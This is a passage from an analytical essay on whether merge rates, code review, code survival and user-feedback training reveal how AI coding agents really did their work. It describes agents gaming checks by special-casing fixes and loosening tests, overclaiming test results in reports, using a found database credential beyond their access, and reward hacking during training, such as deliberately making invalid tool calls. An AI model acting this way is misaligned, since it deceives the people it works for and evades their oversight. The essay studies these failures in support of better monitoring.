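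Teams should record changes to tests separately. A team could keep a copy of the tests from before the run and run them on the final code. It could also list every test that the agent edited, deleted or set to be skipped, including any changes to snapshot files. Some of these changes will be legitimate, so someone should review the list rather than automatically count the run as a failure.

All of these checks test for problems that someone anticipated. Few people would have written a rule against reading a Python cache, so some critics also want people or models to read a random sample of whole runs. The reader compares the task with everything the agent did and judges whether the person who set the task would have forbidden any step.

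The sample can be small if the problem is common. If a proportion *p* of runs take an objectionable route, the chance of finding at least one in a sample of *n* is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. When *p* is 2%, reading 50 runs gives a 64% chance and reading 150 gives a 95% chance. In the A/B test, a company that read 20 of B's 78 credited tasks would find about two hidden special cases on average, with a 92% chance of finding at least one. For a problem that occurs in one run in 10,000, it would need to read about 30,000 runs to have a 95% chance of finding at least one. These figures assume that the reader recognises every case, so real samples would have to be larger.

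### What these records cost

A full log copies whatever the agent saw. In the case of the fix made with a found credential, the log that proves the misuse could also contain the database password and the customers' details, so the shop would have to protect the log as well as the database. The log would also show the developer's prompts and mistakes, which she may not want her manager to read.

Redaction only partly helps. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026), a study of 20,574 real sessions, used a model to find episodes where an agent had departed from what the developer wanted. It told the model to quote the conversation as evidence for each episode, and to remove names, email addresses, keys and other secrets. But the model has to read the secrets to remove them, and sometimes a secret is also the evidence, for example when the question is whose access token the agent used.

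Agent runs can be so long that even a small team could read only a few of them, and models would have to read most of them. In Yang and colleagues' study, agents made an average of 35 tool calls to deal with a single disputed claim. Cursor reports that its training runs can reach hundreds of thousands of tokens, the short pieces of text that a model processes, and 200,000 tokens is about the length of a long novel.

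Those models will make mistakes, but how many can depend heavily on their instructions. Yang and colleagues built a detector on GPT-6 Astra that compares each claim in a report with the record of the run, using a list of common types of false claim. It found 87% of the false or unsupported claims, and 91% of its alarms were correct. When the researchers just asked the same model to find any unfaithful claims, it found only 60%, and 79% of its alarms were correct. When a detector and a person disagree, it isn't always clear which is right. In one case, the detector flagged a claim that an installation command had created a file, because the agent hadn't checked that the file was there. The researchers had accepted the claim because the command normally creates that file.

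A much smaller share of the detector's alarms would be correct if unfaithful claims were rare. About a fifth of the claims in that test were unfaithful, and the detector wrongly flagged 2.2% of the faithful ones. If it were equally accurate on 10,000 claims of which only 100 were unfaithful, it would catch 87 of them but also flag about 220 faithful claims, so more than 70% of its alarms would be false. A team that uses such a detector needs someone to check the alarms and shouldn't treat the number of alarms as a measure of misconduct.

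The people who want to study the logs may not have them. Claude Code's detailed export is for the customer, who has to turn it on, and Cursor's customers can run cloud agents on their own machines. A vendor may therefore be able to count finished tasks across all its customers but not check how its agents finished them. Each customer can examine only its own runs, so it can't tell whether a problem is widespread or specific to its own projects.

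The logs may also be gone by the time anyone tries to read them. Cursor keeps the stream of tool calls from a cloud agent for a limited period, and a request after that may return an error. Cursor advises customers who get this error to look up the run's final state, which includes its status, its duration, any branches the agent pushed, and the agent's last message.

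## Whether reviewers see how the work was done

A merge rate can reflect an objectionable way of doing the work only if the pull request contains some sign of it and someone looks at that part before the merge. Even the careful reviewer that defenders of merge rates tend to imagine can't notice a problem the pull request doesn't show.

### What is on the page

A reviewer on GitHub sees the description, the diff, the results of automated checks and the discussion. In the export job, the diff shows the special-cased fix and the loosened test, but not the query on the customer database or the false claim about the tests.

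Reviewers can sometimes open the record of an agent's run from the pull request. *Merged, Not Measured* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a study of agents' attempts to make software faster, describes a pull request that Devin opened for the scheduling product cal.com. The description included a link to Devin's run and a claim that a slow function now took 70 milliseconds instead of about 6 seconds. One maintainer suggested a stricter time limit for the new test, another approved the change, and the first merged it 1.1 hours after it was opened. Nobody in the discussion reported repeating the measurement, even though this pull request got more attention than most agent pull requests do.

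### How often somebody looks

In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) found no recorded review on 61.4% of the agent pull requests in AIDev's curated set. Of those with a review, 58.8% had reviews only from AI agents, so people reviewed about 16% of the total.

That figure makes agents' work look more neglected than it is, because many of these repositories may have little formal review for anyone. In the repositories where Duma and colleagues could compare agents with humans, people reviewed 30.1% of agents' pull requests and 30.8% of human ones. The comments differed more, with instructions to an AI tool making up 26% of human comments on agents' pull requests and under 2% of those on human pull requests. Some of the remaining comments don't assess the code either, such as "thanks" and "lgtm" (looks good to me).

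When a pull request has no recorded review, the developer who launched the agent may still have read every line in her editor and had no reason to leave herself a comment. But then the only person who checked the work is the one who asked for it. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) finds that this is much more common with agents. The figures below are averages across projects, and the "author" of an agent's pull request is the person who invoked the agent.

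| Human reviewers | Agents' pull requests | Human pull requests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.5% | 30.5% |
| Only the author | 40.1% | 21.5% |
| One other person | 4.6% | 18.7% |
| Several people | 20.8% | 29.3% |

The developer who launches an agent often merges its pull request too. In Qi and colleagues' data, developers who launched Codex, Cursor or Claude Code did between 81% and 95% of the merges themselves, depending on the agent. Of 306 such merges, 209 came within an hour of the pull request being opened, and 97% of those 209 had no written comment from any person.

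The owner of wavesurfer.js, an audio library, merged a 19-line Codex fix after four minutes. The fix was supposed to save the result of a calculation so that zooming wouldn't repeat it. The new code checks for a saved value but never saves one, so the calculation still runs each time. This was probably an honest mistake, and a reader could have found it in the diff.

Some reviews that appear to come from humans are also automated. In the crewAI repository, 220 of 283 agent pull requests have a comment from a maintainer's account that opens with a statement that AI agents made the review. On 162 of those 220, it is the only comment from anyone other than the pull request's author.

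### One developer or several

Raida and Hou (2026), in *Early Adoption of Agentic Coding Tools by GitHub Projects*, counted the people who handled each of 25,264 merged or closed pull requests by Copilot, Codex and Claude Code from May to July 2025. The paper reports that in 78.9% of them, a single developer both reviewed the agent's work and committed code, although the count it gives, 19,488, is 77.1% of the total. In another 9.8%, one person reviewed the work and only the agent committed code.

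Raida and Hou seem to use "reviewed" broadly. They identified participants from merge and close events as well as from reviews and comments, so someone who only merged a pull request probably counts as its reviewer. That would explain why nearly all their pull requests have a reviewer, while Duma and colleagues found no review on most pull requests from the same dataset. The 78.9% is good evidence that few people handled each change, but weaker evidence that anyone read it closely.

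Raida told Help Net Security, for *Small teams are the heaviest users of AI coding agents*, that the merge rate was 81.2% with a single reviewer and 80.3% with several people. A buyer therefore can't tell from a high merge rate whether a second person checked the work.

A second reviewer may still make a difference even though the rates are similar. Single reviewers most often reviewed new features, while groups most often reviewed fixes, and teams may bring in a second person when a change looks risky. A second reviewer who finds a problem can also have it corrected, and the pull request then counts as merged.

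Suppose a team sends 100 risky changes to a second reviewer, who closes 20 without merging them and has faults corrected in 30 others before they are merged. The merge rate is 80%. A lone developer who closes 20 of 100 routine changes and merges the rest untouched also has a merge rate of 80%. The merge rate doesn't show that the second reviewer kept the faults in 30 changes out of the main code.

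Heavier use of agents didn't seem to bring in more reviewers. Among small teams with more than 30 agent pull requests in the three months, most pull requests still had one reviewer. Some of these projects may have only one active maintainer and so nobody else to review the code.

### Thirty merged fixes, measured again

A merged change can also fail to do what its description claims. Performance fixes are useful for checking such claims because others can measure whether the software became faster. Among 71,677 agent pull requests from before late October 2025, Qi and colleagues identified 1,262 that attempted to fix a performance problem, such as slow code or excessive memory use. Projects had merged 57% of the ones they had reached a decision on.

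The researchers tested 30 merged fixes as follows:

1. They chose fixes that changed at least one test and that they could run without a network, a database or a user interface.
2. They built the software as it was just before and just after each fix.
3. They ran the same operation on both versions at three sizes of workload. Each version ran 12 times at each size, in an alternating order.
4. They counted a fix as delivering if, on the largest workload, the new version cost at least 5% less and the difference was statistically clear. If the pull request claimed a specific improvement, the confidence interval for the measured gain also had to reach it.

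Eighteen of the 30 fixes met this standard. Three made the software faster but fell short of what was claimed, and nine produced no significant gain or made it slower. Ten of the 30 came with a specific numerical claim, and only four of those achieved it.

Qi and colleagues also generated extra tests for the changed lines and compared the two versions' outputs. Of the 30 fixes, 14 changed the software's behaviour in a way that the description didn't mention. A rate limiter, which restricts how often each client can use a service, let blocked clients through once more than 1,024 were active. A faster search in a Java library could no longer find a key inserted in descending order.

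The failure rate may be higher than for merged performance fixes in general, because the researchers favoured small, self-contained changes, whose gains disappear most easily. The agents also date from 2025, and a fix can fail without the agent having been dishonest. But these results are strong evidence that maintainers merge fixes whose claimed benefits nobody has checked.

In a smaller test of 23 rejected fixes that reported a measurement, 13 claims also failed, four held up partly and six held up. The researchers chose and tested these fixes differently from the accepted ones, so comparing the two groups can't show whether maintainers are good at picking fixes that work.

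### Tests that pass with or without the fix

All 30 merged fixes came with a change to a test, which might have reassured a reviewer. Qi and colleagues were also able to run those tests on the old code for 28 of the fixes, and for 17 of those 28 the tests passed without the fix.

A test is evidence that a fix works only if it would be less likely to pass without a working fix. By Bayes' rule:

odds that the fix works after the test passes = odds before × P(pass | fix works) / P(pass | fix does not work)

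A test that passes on the unfixed code will generally also pass when the fix achieves nothing. The probability of a pass is then close to 1 whether or not the fix works, so the ratio of the two probabilities is about 1 and the odds that the fix works stay about the same.

One Copilot pull request for the build tool rsbuild added a test that required a function to process 100 file paths within 100 milliseconds. The old code took about 0.04 milliseconds, so the function could become 2,000 times slower and still pass.

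The export job could have the same problem. Suppose the agent adds a test with an order placed at noon in New York. That time falls on the same date in UTC, so the test passes on both the broken job and the repaired one. A reviewer can't tell from "added a test, all tests pass" whether the job handles late orders correctly.

Such a test can still show that a change hasn't broken something that used to work. This matters for performance fixes, because faster code should normally give the same answers. But the unmentioned changes in behaviour affected inputs that the tests didn't cover.

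Tests also seem to have little effect on the decision to merge. Projects merged 55% of the performance fixes that changed a test and 58% of those that didn't. *When AI Teammates Meet Code Review* (Nachuma and Zibran, 2026) also found no significant link between added tests and merging across AIDev's curated set, after accounting for factors such as the size of the change and whether anyone reviewed it.

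### Mocks, snapshots and deleted tests

Agents may also write tests that are too detached from the real software by overusing mocks, which are stand-ins for real components such as databases. A test that uses a mock is reliable only to the extent that the mock behaves like the real component. In *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?*, Hora and Robbes (2026) examined more than 1.2 million commits from 2025 in repositories set up for coding agents. Among commits that changed tests, 36% of those by agents added a mock, compared with 26% of the rest.

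For example, an agent could test the export job against a mock database that stores orders in New York time, while the shop's real database uses UTC. The test would pass. The mock is in the diff, but the reviewer would have to know that the real database uses UTC to see the problem.

The study doesn't show that the extra mocks were excessive, and mocks often make tests faster and more reliable. Some of the "other" commits may also include unlabelled work by agents. Hora and Robbes recommend that teams put guidance on mocking in agents' instruction files.

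There is less evidence on deleted tests. Among the 472 performance fixes in Qi and colleagues' data that changed tests, only three mainly removed them. About 30% updated existing tests, for example by renaming a function or replacing a snapshot of the expected output. Most of these updates are probably legitimate, but the categories don't distinguish a necessary update from a weakened test. One fix changed 222 test files, and few reviewers would have read them all.

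### Descriptions that don't match the diff

Reviewers often rely on a pull request's description to decide what to check. Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, compared descriptions with code changes in 23,247 agent pull requests. They scored each pull request automatically, based on factors such as whether one that mentions tests changes any. The scoring flagged 406 (1.7%) as clearly mismatched.

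On examples that the researchers labelled by hand, the score found only 55% of the mismatches, and 74% of its flags were correct. If those rates held for the whole set, the true share would be about 2.4%. The researchers also sorted 432 partly or wholly mismatched descriptions by type. Of these, 45% described changes that the agent hadn't made, and 22% left out significant changes that it had made.

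Projects merged 28.3% of the flagged pull requests and 80.0% of the rest, but this gap is only limited evidence that reviewers catch false descriptions. Much of it comes from Copilot, which accounts for 234 of the 406 flagged cases and had only 3.4% of those merged. Without Copilot, the rates are about 62% and 83%. Gong and colleagues advise reviewers to look for empty diffs and placeholder text such as "[WIP]" (work in progress), so many of the Copilot cases may have been unfinished, and a reviewer can reject an empty pull request without detecting a false claim.

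Other studies are fairly positive about agents' descriptions. *How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* (2026) finds that the descriptions are generally consistent with the diff. *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment* (2026) finds that agents describe individual commits better than people do, but that people are better at summarising a whole pull request.

All of these studies compare the description with the code, so they can miss a description that matches the diff but makes a false claim about the run, like the one in the overclaimed fix. Qi and colleagues found a real example in a rejected pull request for an add-on to the 3D program Blender. It presented two timings as before and after the change, but both came from the same version of the code.

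### What reviewers comment on

Reviewers' comments give some idea of what they look for. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) summarises a study by Haider and Zimmermann of 19,450 comments on agents' pull requests. Besides correctness, reviewers often commented on documentation, refactoring, style, testing and security, all of which concern the finished code.

Some reviewers look beyond the diff. Farrag (2026), in *Reviewing Beyond the Change*, searched 92,042 comments on agents' pull requests for the names of existing functions, files and other items outside the change, and found them in 6.5% of the comments. In one case, an agent had edited documentation, and the reviewer suggested highlighting a different function, defined in a file the agent hadn't touched. The reviewer had to know the project as well as the diff to suggest this.

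The 6.5% is probably an underestimate, because Farrag's method misses many references. But the study covers only references to other code, not to the agent's commands or the data it read. It also finds a similar pattern for human pull requests, so it gives little reason to think that reviewers investigate an agent's work differently from a person's.

We might expect reviewers to be most careful about security. *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* identified 1,293 security-related pull requests by agents, about 4% of AIDev's curated set. Projects merged these less often than agents' other pull requests and took longer to decide on them. The paper interprets this as closer human scrutiny, which is plausible. Waiting time is an indirect measure of scrutiny, though, because it includes the time before anyone looks at the pull request.

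Rejection was more closely associated with complexity and wordiness than with explicit security topics. If reviewers object mostly to changes that are hard to read, they may be less suspicious of short changes, such as a special-cased fix or a loosened test.

### What rejection and stricter rules can do

Defenders of merge rates can reply that reviewers don't approve code automatically. Projects closed 21.6% of the pull requests in AIDev's curated set without merging them, according to Nachuma and Zibran, and the maintainers in METR's study rejected about half of the solutions that had passed the tests. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* cites a study of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-generated code than for human-written code.

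Reviews can improve the work as well as block it. Nachuma and Zibran read 60 pull requests closely, half of them merged. In all 30 that merged, a reviewer gave specific feedback and the agent revised its code in response. Reviewers can also expose weak claims. When Copilot proposed a speed-up for a set of modifications to the game Skyrim, a reviewer asked how much it would save in practice. Copilot replied that the gains were "much smaller than initially described", and the pull request closed four hours after it opened.

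This is good evidence that merges are not automatic, but weaker evidence that reviewers notice when the work was done in an objectionable way. In Qi and colleagues' data, 61% of rejected performance fixes had no stated reason, and reviewers asked for a measurement in only 3%.

Rejection can also depend on who opened the pull request. Devin proposed deleting two lines of code from crewAI, received an AI-written review but no approval, and closed the pull request for inactivity eight days later. Four weeks after that, a human developer proposed deleting the same two lines, and another contributor approved the change within seven minutes.

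Stricter rules on tests would be more dependable than hoping that someone notices. Qi and colleagues suggest that a performance test is useful evidence once it fails on the old code and passes on the new. A project could apply the same rule to tests for bug fixes and have a program check it automatically. Here is what it would do for the export job, if it covered edited tests as well as new ones:

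| Ending | Test on the old code | Test on the new code | Does the rule block it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proper fix | Fails | Passes | No |
| Special-cased fix | Fails | Passes | No |
| Loosened test | Passes | Passes | Yes |
| Found-credential fix | Fails | Passes | No |
| Overclaimed fix | Fails | Passes | No |

The rule blocks the loosened test because the edited test passes even on the broken job. It would need exceptions for tests that guard existing behaviour, which should pass on both versions. It doesn't block the special-cased fix.

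Projects can also require a second person to approve any change to an existing test. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that open-source projects with AI policies generally allow AI assistance but require disclosure, human involvement and accountability. It cites studies linking such policies to more disclosure and more extensive review. Disclosure may prompt a reviewer to look harder, but a reviewer told only that an agent wrote the code still won't know what else the agent did.

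Automated review could help make up for reviewers' limited attention. *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (Selvanayagam and Ghaleb, 2026) uses the term "closed-loop AI review" for cases where one AI agent contributes code and another reviews it. An automated reviewer could read all 222 changed test files in a single pull request, and could flag the special case in the export job even when the developer is about to merge her own agent's work.

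An automated reviewer that reads only the diff will miss the fix that used a found credential, just as a human reviewer would. A project could require agents to attach the run log whenever they had access to credentials or customer data, and have someone check the log before the merge.

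## Whether time exposes what review missed

A reviewer may spend only a few minutes on a change that the project then runs for months. Defenders of retention as a success signal argue that if the code is bad, somebody will eventually rewrite it, revert it or trace an incident to it. A change that is still in the codebase after a year has passed a much longer test than any review, or than the ten minutes over which Ziegler and colleagues followed suggestions in the editor.

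There is some evidence that time exposes what review missed. *Who Finishes the Job?* (Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett, 2026) cites a study by Liu and colleagues of problems that agents introduced and an automated code checker could find. Only 22.7% of them were still in the latest version of the projects. *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?* (Xia and Miller, 2026) found that agents' code needed about 6% more maintenance for each additional ten percentage points in the share of pull requests a project merged without review. This suggests that some of what review would have caught surfaces later. But the six project characteristics the paper examined, including this one, together explained only 6% of the variation between projects.

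### How researchers compute the later signals

Line survival is the most detailed of these signals. Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026), in *Will It Survive?*, computed it as follows:

1. They took every line that a merged pull request had added to a source file.
2. They used Git, the system that stores a project's history, to find the last commit in which the line still existed.
3. They counted the next commit to that file as the one that changed or deleted the line.
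4. If the line was still there when the study ended, they recorded only that it had survived at least that long.

Researchers usually compare two groups of lines with a hazard ratio. A ratio of 0.83 for agents means that at any given time, a surviving agent line is 17% less likely to change than a surviving human line.

Churn measures how much people rework recent code. GitClear, a company that analyses code histories, counts the share of lines reverted or updated within two weeks of being written. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) instead counts later commits to a pull request's most-changed file over 90 days, per 100 lines in the pull request. Dividing by size makes large pull requests look stable. Two later commits give a churn of 3.8 for a 52-line pull request, the human median in the study, but only 0.4 for a 495-line one, the median for Claude Code. Claude Code has the lowest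 churn in the study, but its advantage over people is negligible when commits are not divided by size.

The revert rate is the share of merged changes that somebody later undoes. Kraishan looked for commits to the same file whose messages described a revert.

Takerngsaksiri and colleagues searched for follow-up fixes to 4,505 merged agent pull requests. A later pull request counted as a candidate if the dataset labelled it as a fix, it was merged within 30 days, and it edited at least one of the same files. They then used a language model, which they checked against human judgements, to decide whether each candidate repaired the specific change in the first pull request. Of the agent merges, 22.9% had a candidate fix but only 4.5% had a verified one, so most later fixes to the same files were for something else.

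Change failure rate is the share of releases to users that cause a failure someone has to repair, for example by rolling back to the previous version. To calculate it, a team needs records of releases and incidents, and has to trace each incident to the release that caused it. Git alone doesn't contain this information, and none of the studies in this section reports the rate.

### Why good code disappears and bad code stays

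Developers often change lines that had nothing wrong with them, for example when they rename a variable or tidy a function. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) reports that 18.8% of the changes to lines' content affected only spaces and line breaks. A study that identifies lines by their position in the file also counts lines that only moved because someone inserted a line above them. This method recorded about twice as many changes as one that followed each line as it moved.

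Generated files and copied third-party code also distort the comparison, since projects replace them wholesale. In the earlier of these two studies, about a third of human lines were in such files, compared with under 4% of agents' lines. With these files included, 50% of human lines had changed, rather than 30%.

Some early changes are the next step of the same job. The November re-analysis examined 20 cases in which Devin had changed its own merged code, and in 14 of them the change continued the original task or a series of similar ones.

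Code can also survive because nobody is working on the project. Every line in an abandoned project survives for this reason. The researchers excluded such projects, but a company that measures retention across all its repositories might not. Even in active projects, some files change much more often than others. Rahman and colleagues tried to predict whether anyone would later change a file that an agent had worked on. Predictions based on the file's size and recent changes had an AUROC of 0.78, compared with 0.70 for predictions based on the code itself. Retention therefore reflects how actively a file is edited at least as much as what the agent wrote in it. The researchers also warn that survival doesn't imply quality.

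### What happened to agents' merged code

The main studies disagree about whether agents' code does better or worse than people's. The brackets contain 95% confidence intervals.

| Study | Code followed | Time after merge | Comparison | Result for agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takerngsaksiri and colleagues | 2,012 agent pull requests from the first half of 2025 | 30 days | 4,063 human pull requests | 3.68% had a verified fix, against 2.34%; odds ratio within shared repositories 1.62 (1.10–2.39) |
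| Kraishan | 26,283 agent and human pull requests, December 2024 to July 2025 | 90 days | Human pull requests from 810 repositories | Codex reverted 6.1% of the time and Devin 14.5%, against 11.5% for people; no clear difference for Copilot, Cursor or Claude Code |
| Rahman and colleagues | 648,959 lines in 215 repositories | At least 5 months, to December 2025 | Human lines in the same repositories | Hazard ratio for any change 0.83 (0.75–0.93) |
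| Xia and Miller | Lines in 182 repositories, May 2025 to May 2026 | Up to 13 months | Human lines in the same repositories | Hazard ratio for any change 1.11 (0.85–1.45); for corrective changes, mostly bug fixes, 1.49 (1.05–2.12) |

The ratio of 0.83 was calculated by giving every pull request equal weight. If every line counts equally, the ratio becomes 0.91, with an interval from 0.69 to 1.20, so the difference is no longer clear. The difference also comes mainly from Copilot and Codex. Cursor and Claude Code had too few pull requests in the study to support a conclusion.

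A fifth study, by Popescu and colleagues, tracked code for up to three weeks. According to the November re-analysis, it found that human commits kept all their added lines slightly more often than commits by any of the five agents studied.

For that re-analysis, Rahman and colleagues ran 88 versions of the comparison on the lines from their first study, varying choices such as how to follow a line and how to weight it. In all but one version, code from agents that a developer supervises, mostly Copilot, lasted about as long as human code or longer. For Devin, the result depended heavily on these choices. One pull request contained 41.7% of Devin's lines, and people had changed only 4.8% of those. In comparisons across repositories, 15 of 22 versions showed that Devin's code changed sooner than people's when the researchers treated every line as independent. Only 3 did, about as many as chance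 would produce, when they accounted for the tendency of lines in one repository to change together.

Xia and Miller's finding that agents' code receives more repairs is the most relevant result here, but it is less certain than it appears in the table because it depends on which later commits are counted as repairs. Rahman and colleagues applied a similar design to their own data and got a hazard ratio of 0.68 when they classified commits mainly by keywords and 1.37 when they used language models, neither clearly different from 1. After they corrected for the models' mistakes, repairs made up about 24% of the commits that changed agents' code, and the share for human code was almost the same. Xia and Miller's classifier did agree closely with human labels on a sample of 100 commits, so their finding may still be right for their projects.

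I think people probably change agents' merged code about as often as their own, and perhaps repair it a little more often. In Xia and Miller's data, bug fixes had changed 4.0% of agents' lines within 180 days, compared with 2.7% of human lines, so the extra repairs are few in absolute terms. Some of the "human" code may also involve unlabelled AI help, which would hide part of any difference.

### Why reverts are a weak measure

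Nachuma and Zibran decided against using reverts as a main outcome because a revert can come from refactoring, redesign or other maintenance as well as from a mistaken merge. A team may revert a good feature because it has changed its plans.

Searching for reverts also misses many real repairs. Kraishan points out that commit messages don't reveal silent rewrites, where a developer replaces the bad code without calling it a revert. His method, as he describes it, could also count reverts of unrelated changes to the same file, which may partly explain why the human rate is as high as 11.5%.

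Codex's low revert rate may partly reflect which repositories its pull requests come from. Kraishan's human pull requests all come from 810 repositories, which contain 9,750 agent pull requests in total. His revert figure for Codex covers 17,756 pull requests, so at least 45% of them must come from other repositories. If those are less active projects where people rarely revert anything, Codex would look better than it is. Xia and Miller compared code within repositories and found a hazard ratio for reverts of 1.42, but the interval runs from 0.57 to 3.54, so agents' code could be reverted much less often than people's or much more often.

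### A hidden fault can outlast clumsy code

Even a perfect record of later changes would not reveal faults that nobody noticed, because someone has to notice a fault before they can remove it. Let *q* be the chance that someone notices a fault during the period studied, and *d* the chance that they then remove the code. The code is removed only if both happen, so retention is 1 − *qd*.

Suppose one change contains a serious fault that rarely shows, and another is clumsy but works and hides nothing. People seldom notice the fault, but nearly always remove it when they do. They often notice the clumsy code, but leave it alone half the time because it works. With invented numbers:

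| | Noticed (*q*) | Removed once noticed (*d*) | Retention (1 − *qd*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden fault | 0.05 | 0.9 | 95.5% |
| Clumsy but honest code | 0.6 | 0.5 | 70% |

The code with the hidden fault scores well above the clumsy code on retention. The order would reverse only if people noticed the hidden fault more than a third of the time.

Now suppose two agents each merge 100 changes, of which 80 are good and stay in place. Agent A's other 20 are clumsy, and agent B's other 20 contain hidden faults. On average, A's retention is 94% and B's is 99.1%, so a buyer who relied on retention would choose B.

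Both kinds of problem occur in practice. *Beyond Bug Fixes* (2026) scanned 1,210 merged bug fixes by agents. Most of the new problems were "code smells", signs of poor design that may do no immediate harm. Bugs were less common but often severe. But an automated scanner found these bugs, so they may be easier to notice than the hidden fault in the example.

Unrelated work can make the ranking worse. If *r* is the chance that someone rewrites the code for another reason, independently of the fault, retention becomes (1 − *qd*)(1 − *r*). A faultless function in a frequently edited file with *r* = 0.4 then has a retention of 60%, compared with about 91% for code with the hidden fault in a rarely edited file with *r* = 0.05.

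Defenders can reply that the period is too short. If the values of *q* in the table are monthly chances, and each month is independent, the chance of noticing the hidden fault within a year is 1 − 0.95¹², or 46%. Retention of the code with the hidden fault falls to 59% after a year, while retention of the clumsy code levels off at 50%. The first rate drops below the second in the sixteenth month. So the defenders are right about this kind of fault over a long enough period, but none of the studies in the table followed code for that long, and by then the agent that wrote it has probably been replaced.

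By the same reasoning, if a share *f* of merges contain a fault, the rate of follow-up fixes is *fqd*. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found follow-up fixes for 3.68% of agents' merges and 2.34% of people's. The difference could mean that agents introduce more faults or that more of their faults get fixed. If 10% of merges in both groups had a fault, the same rates would result from fixing 37% of the faults in agents' merges and 23% of those in people's. The second explanation is plausible because asking an agent for another fix takes little effort, and the agent that wrote the original change also opened 69.6% of the verified fixes. Both rates are minimums, because the method misses fixes that come after 30 days, edit only other files or aren't labelled as fixes.

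### The export job a year later

Time is most likely to expose the special-cased fix. In summer, the job still puts every order placed after 8 pm in New York into the next day's file. An accountant who compares a day's file with that day's card payments would probably notice the mismatch soon. The developer would then find the special case and replace it, and retention would fall, as defenders of the metric expect.

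With the loosened test, the same orders still end up in the wrong files, so the accountant is just as likely to notice. But the developer would fix the export job, which the agent never edited. The loosened test would still pass, so she might have no reason to open it, and the agent's line would survive even though the fault had been found. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues' method wouldn't link the fix to the agent's pull request either, because the two have no file in common.

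The overclaimed fix fails only in winter, so if the team merged it in April, a 30-day or 90-day study would miss the failure. Someone may notice it when an order from late on 31 December appears in the next year's accounts. The repair would be evidence that the code was wrong, but not that the agent had lied about its tests.

The found-credential fix has the same code as the proper fix, so any later bug report, refactoring or change of plan would lead developers to edit either one. Both are therefore equally likely to survive, and tracking the code for longer won't expose the misuse. The shop might still discover it from the database's access log, if there is one and somebody reads it.

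## What happens when the signal becomes a target

The signals described so far mostly measure work that someone would have done anyway. They can also become targets, when a maker trains a model to raise them or a manager asks staff to. According to Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The number then rises partly for reasons unrelated to what it used to indicate.

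Training a coding agent on these signals could make objectionable methods more common even if nobody at the company wants them. For example, if special-casing a test raises the score and no user objects, training makes special-casing more likely.

### Completions trained on acceptances

Cursor trains Tab, its inline completion, on users' decisions to accept or reject suggestions. It uses reinforcement learning, which scores a model's behaviour with a reward and makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jain, 2025) gives a simplified example in which the reward is 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one, and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is *p*, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is 0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*), or *p* − 0.25, so the model does best by showing nothing when the chance is below 25%. The real reward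 is more complicated and also depends on the suggestion's size.

The new model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor and had a 28% higher accept rate. These two changes almost cancel out, so the higher accept rate doesn't mean that users got 28% more help. If users had accepted 300 of the old model's 1,000 suggestions, they would accept about 303 of the new model's 790, assuming that the 28% is relative and that they did the same amount of typing. They would also reject about 490 suggestions instead of 700, which is a benefit because rejected suggestions are distracting.

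GitHub's *The road to better completions* reports that the company originally optimised Copilot for the highest possible acceptance rate, then realised that this could favour many short, simple suggestions, a risk Ziegler and colleagues had pointed out in 2022. GitHub now also counts the characters that users accept and keep, among other measures. An early version trained by reinforcement learning had a different fault, also easy to see on the screen. It wrote overlong completions padded with comments, which GitHub fixed by penalising unnecessary comments.

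### A new Composer every five hours

Cursor also trains Composer, its own model for agent work, on how users respond. In March 2026, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, described the process:

1. Cursor gives users a checkpoint, which is a saved version of the model, and collects billions of tokens from their sessions with it.
2. It converts what the users did into rewards.
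3. It works out how to adjust the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to earn more reward.
4. It tests the new version, partly on its own benchmark, to check that nothing has become significantly worse.
5. If the results are good, it releases the new version to users.

The whole cycle takes about five hours. Cursor wants it to be fast so that each version can be trained on that version's own behaviour. Training on data from an older version would be more likely to push a behaviour past the point where it helps.

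When Cursor doesn't train on real sessions, it usually trains in simulated coding environments. A simulation can imitate a developer's computer quite well, but imitating the developer is much harder, and real sessions avoid that problem.

In an A/B test of Composer 1.5, the agent's edits persisted in the codebase 2.28% more and users sent dissatisfied follow-ups 3.13% less. Latency, the delay before users get a response, fell by 10.3%. Jackson and colleagues don't give the underlying rates, the number of users, or how long after each edit they checked whether it was still there, so it is hard to tell how much the first two changes matter.

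The A/B test may not be an independent check either. Cursor measures agent quality partly by "Keep Rate", the share of an agent's code that remains after fixed intervals, and partly by having a language model read users' replies. If the training rewards draw on the same user responses, which seems likely, agent behavior that raised the rewards without helping users could also look like an improvement in the test.

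### The case for training on real users

Jackson and colleagues think reward hacking is a bigger risk in this kind of training than in a simulation, but harder for a model to get away with. In a simulation, a model that cheats just gets a higher score, while real users want their work done and are less forgiving. If the shop's developer asks Composer to fix the export job and late orders still end up in the wrong file, she may complain or undo the edit, and the reward should fall. An exploit that does raise the reward reveals a fault in the training system, so Jackson and colleagues see each attempted hack as a kind of bug report.

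This argument is good but limited. A benchmark can't catch a special-cased fix that fails only on inputs its tests don't cover, but users will run the code on inputs that no test author thought of. Cursor can also try a corrected reward within hours.

But Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that the argument holds only if "our reward truly captures what users want". The two exploits they describe arose because it didn't. Makers can also find exploits in simulated training, though they have to look for them. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes how staff monitored the model during such training and added rewards when they saw unwanted behaviour, such as long passages of reasoning in code comments. Cursor also found the Composer 2.5 workarounds described earlier by monitoring the model.

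### Broken tool calls

Composer reads files and runs commands through tool calls. Cursor originally discarded any training example with an invalid tool call, so Composer learned to make an invalid call on tasks where it was likely to fail, which avoided a negative reward.

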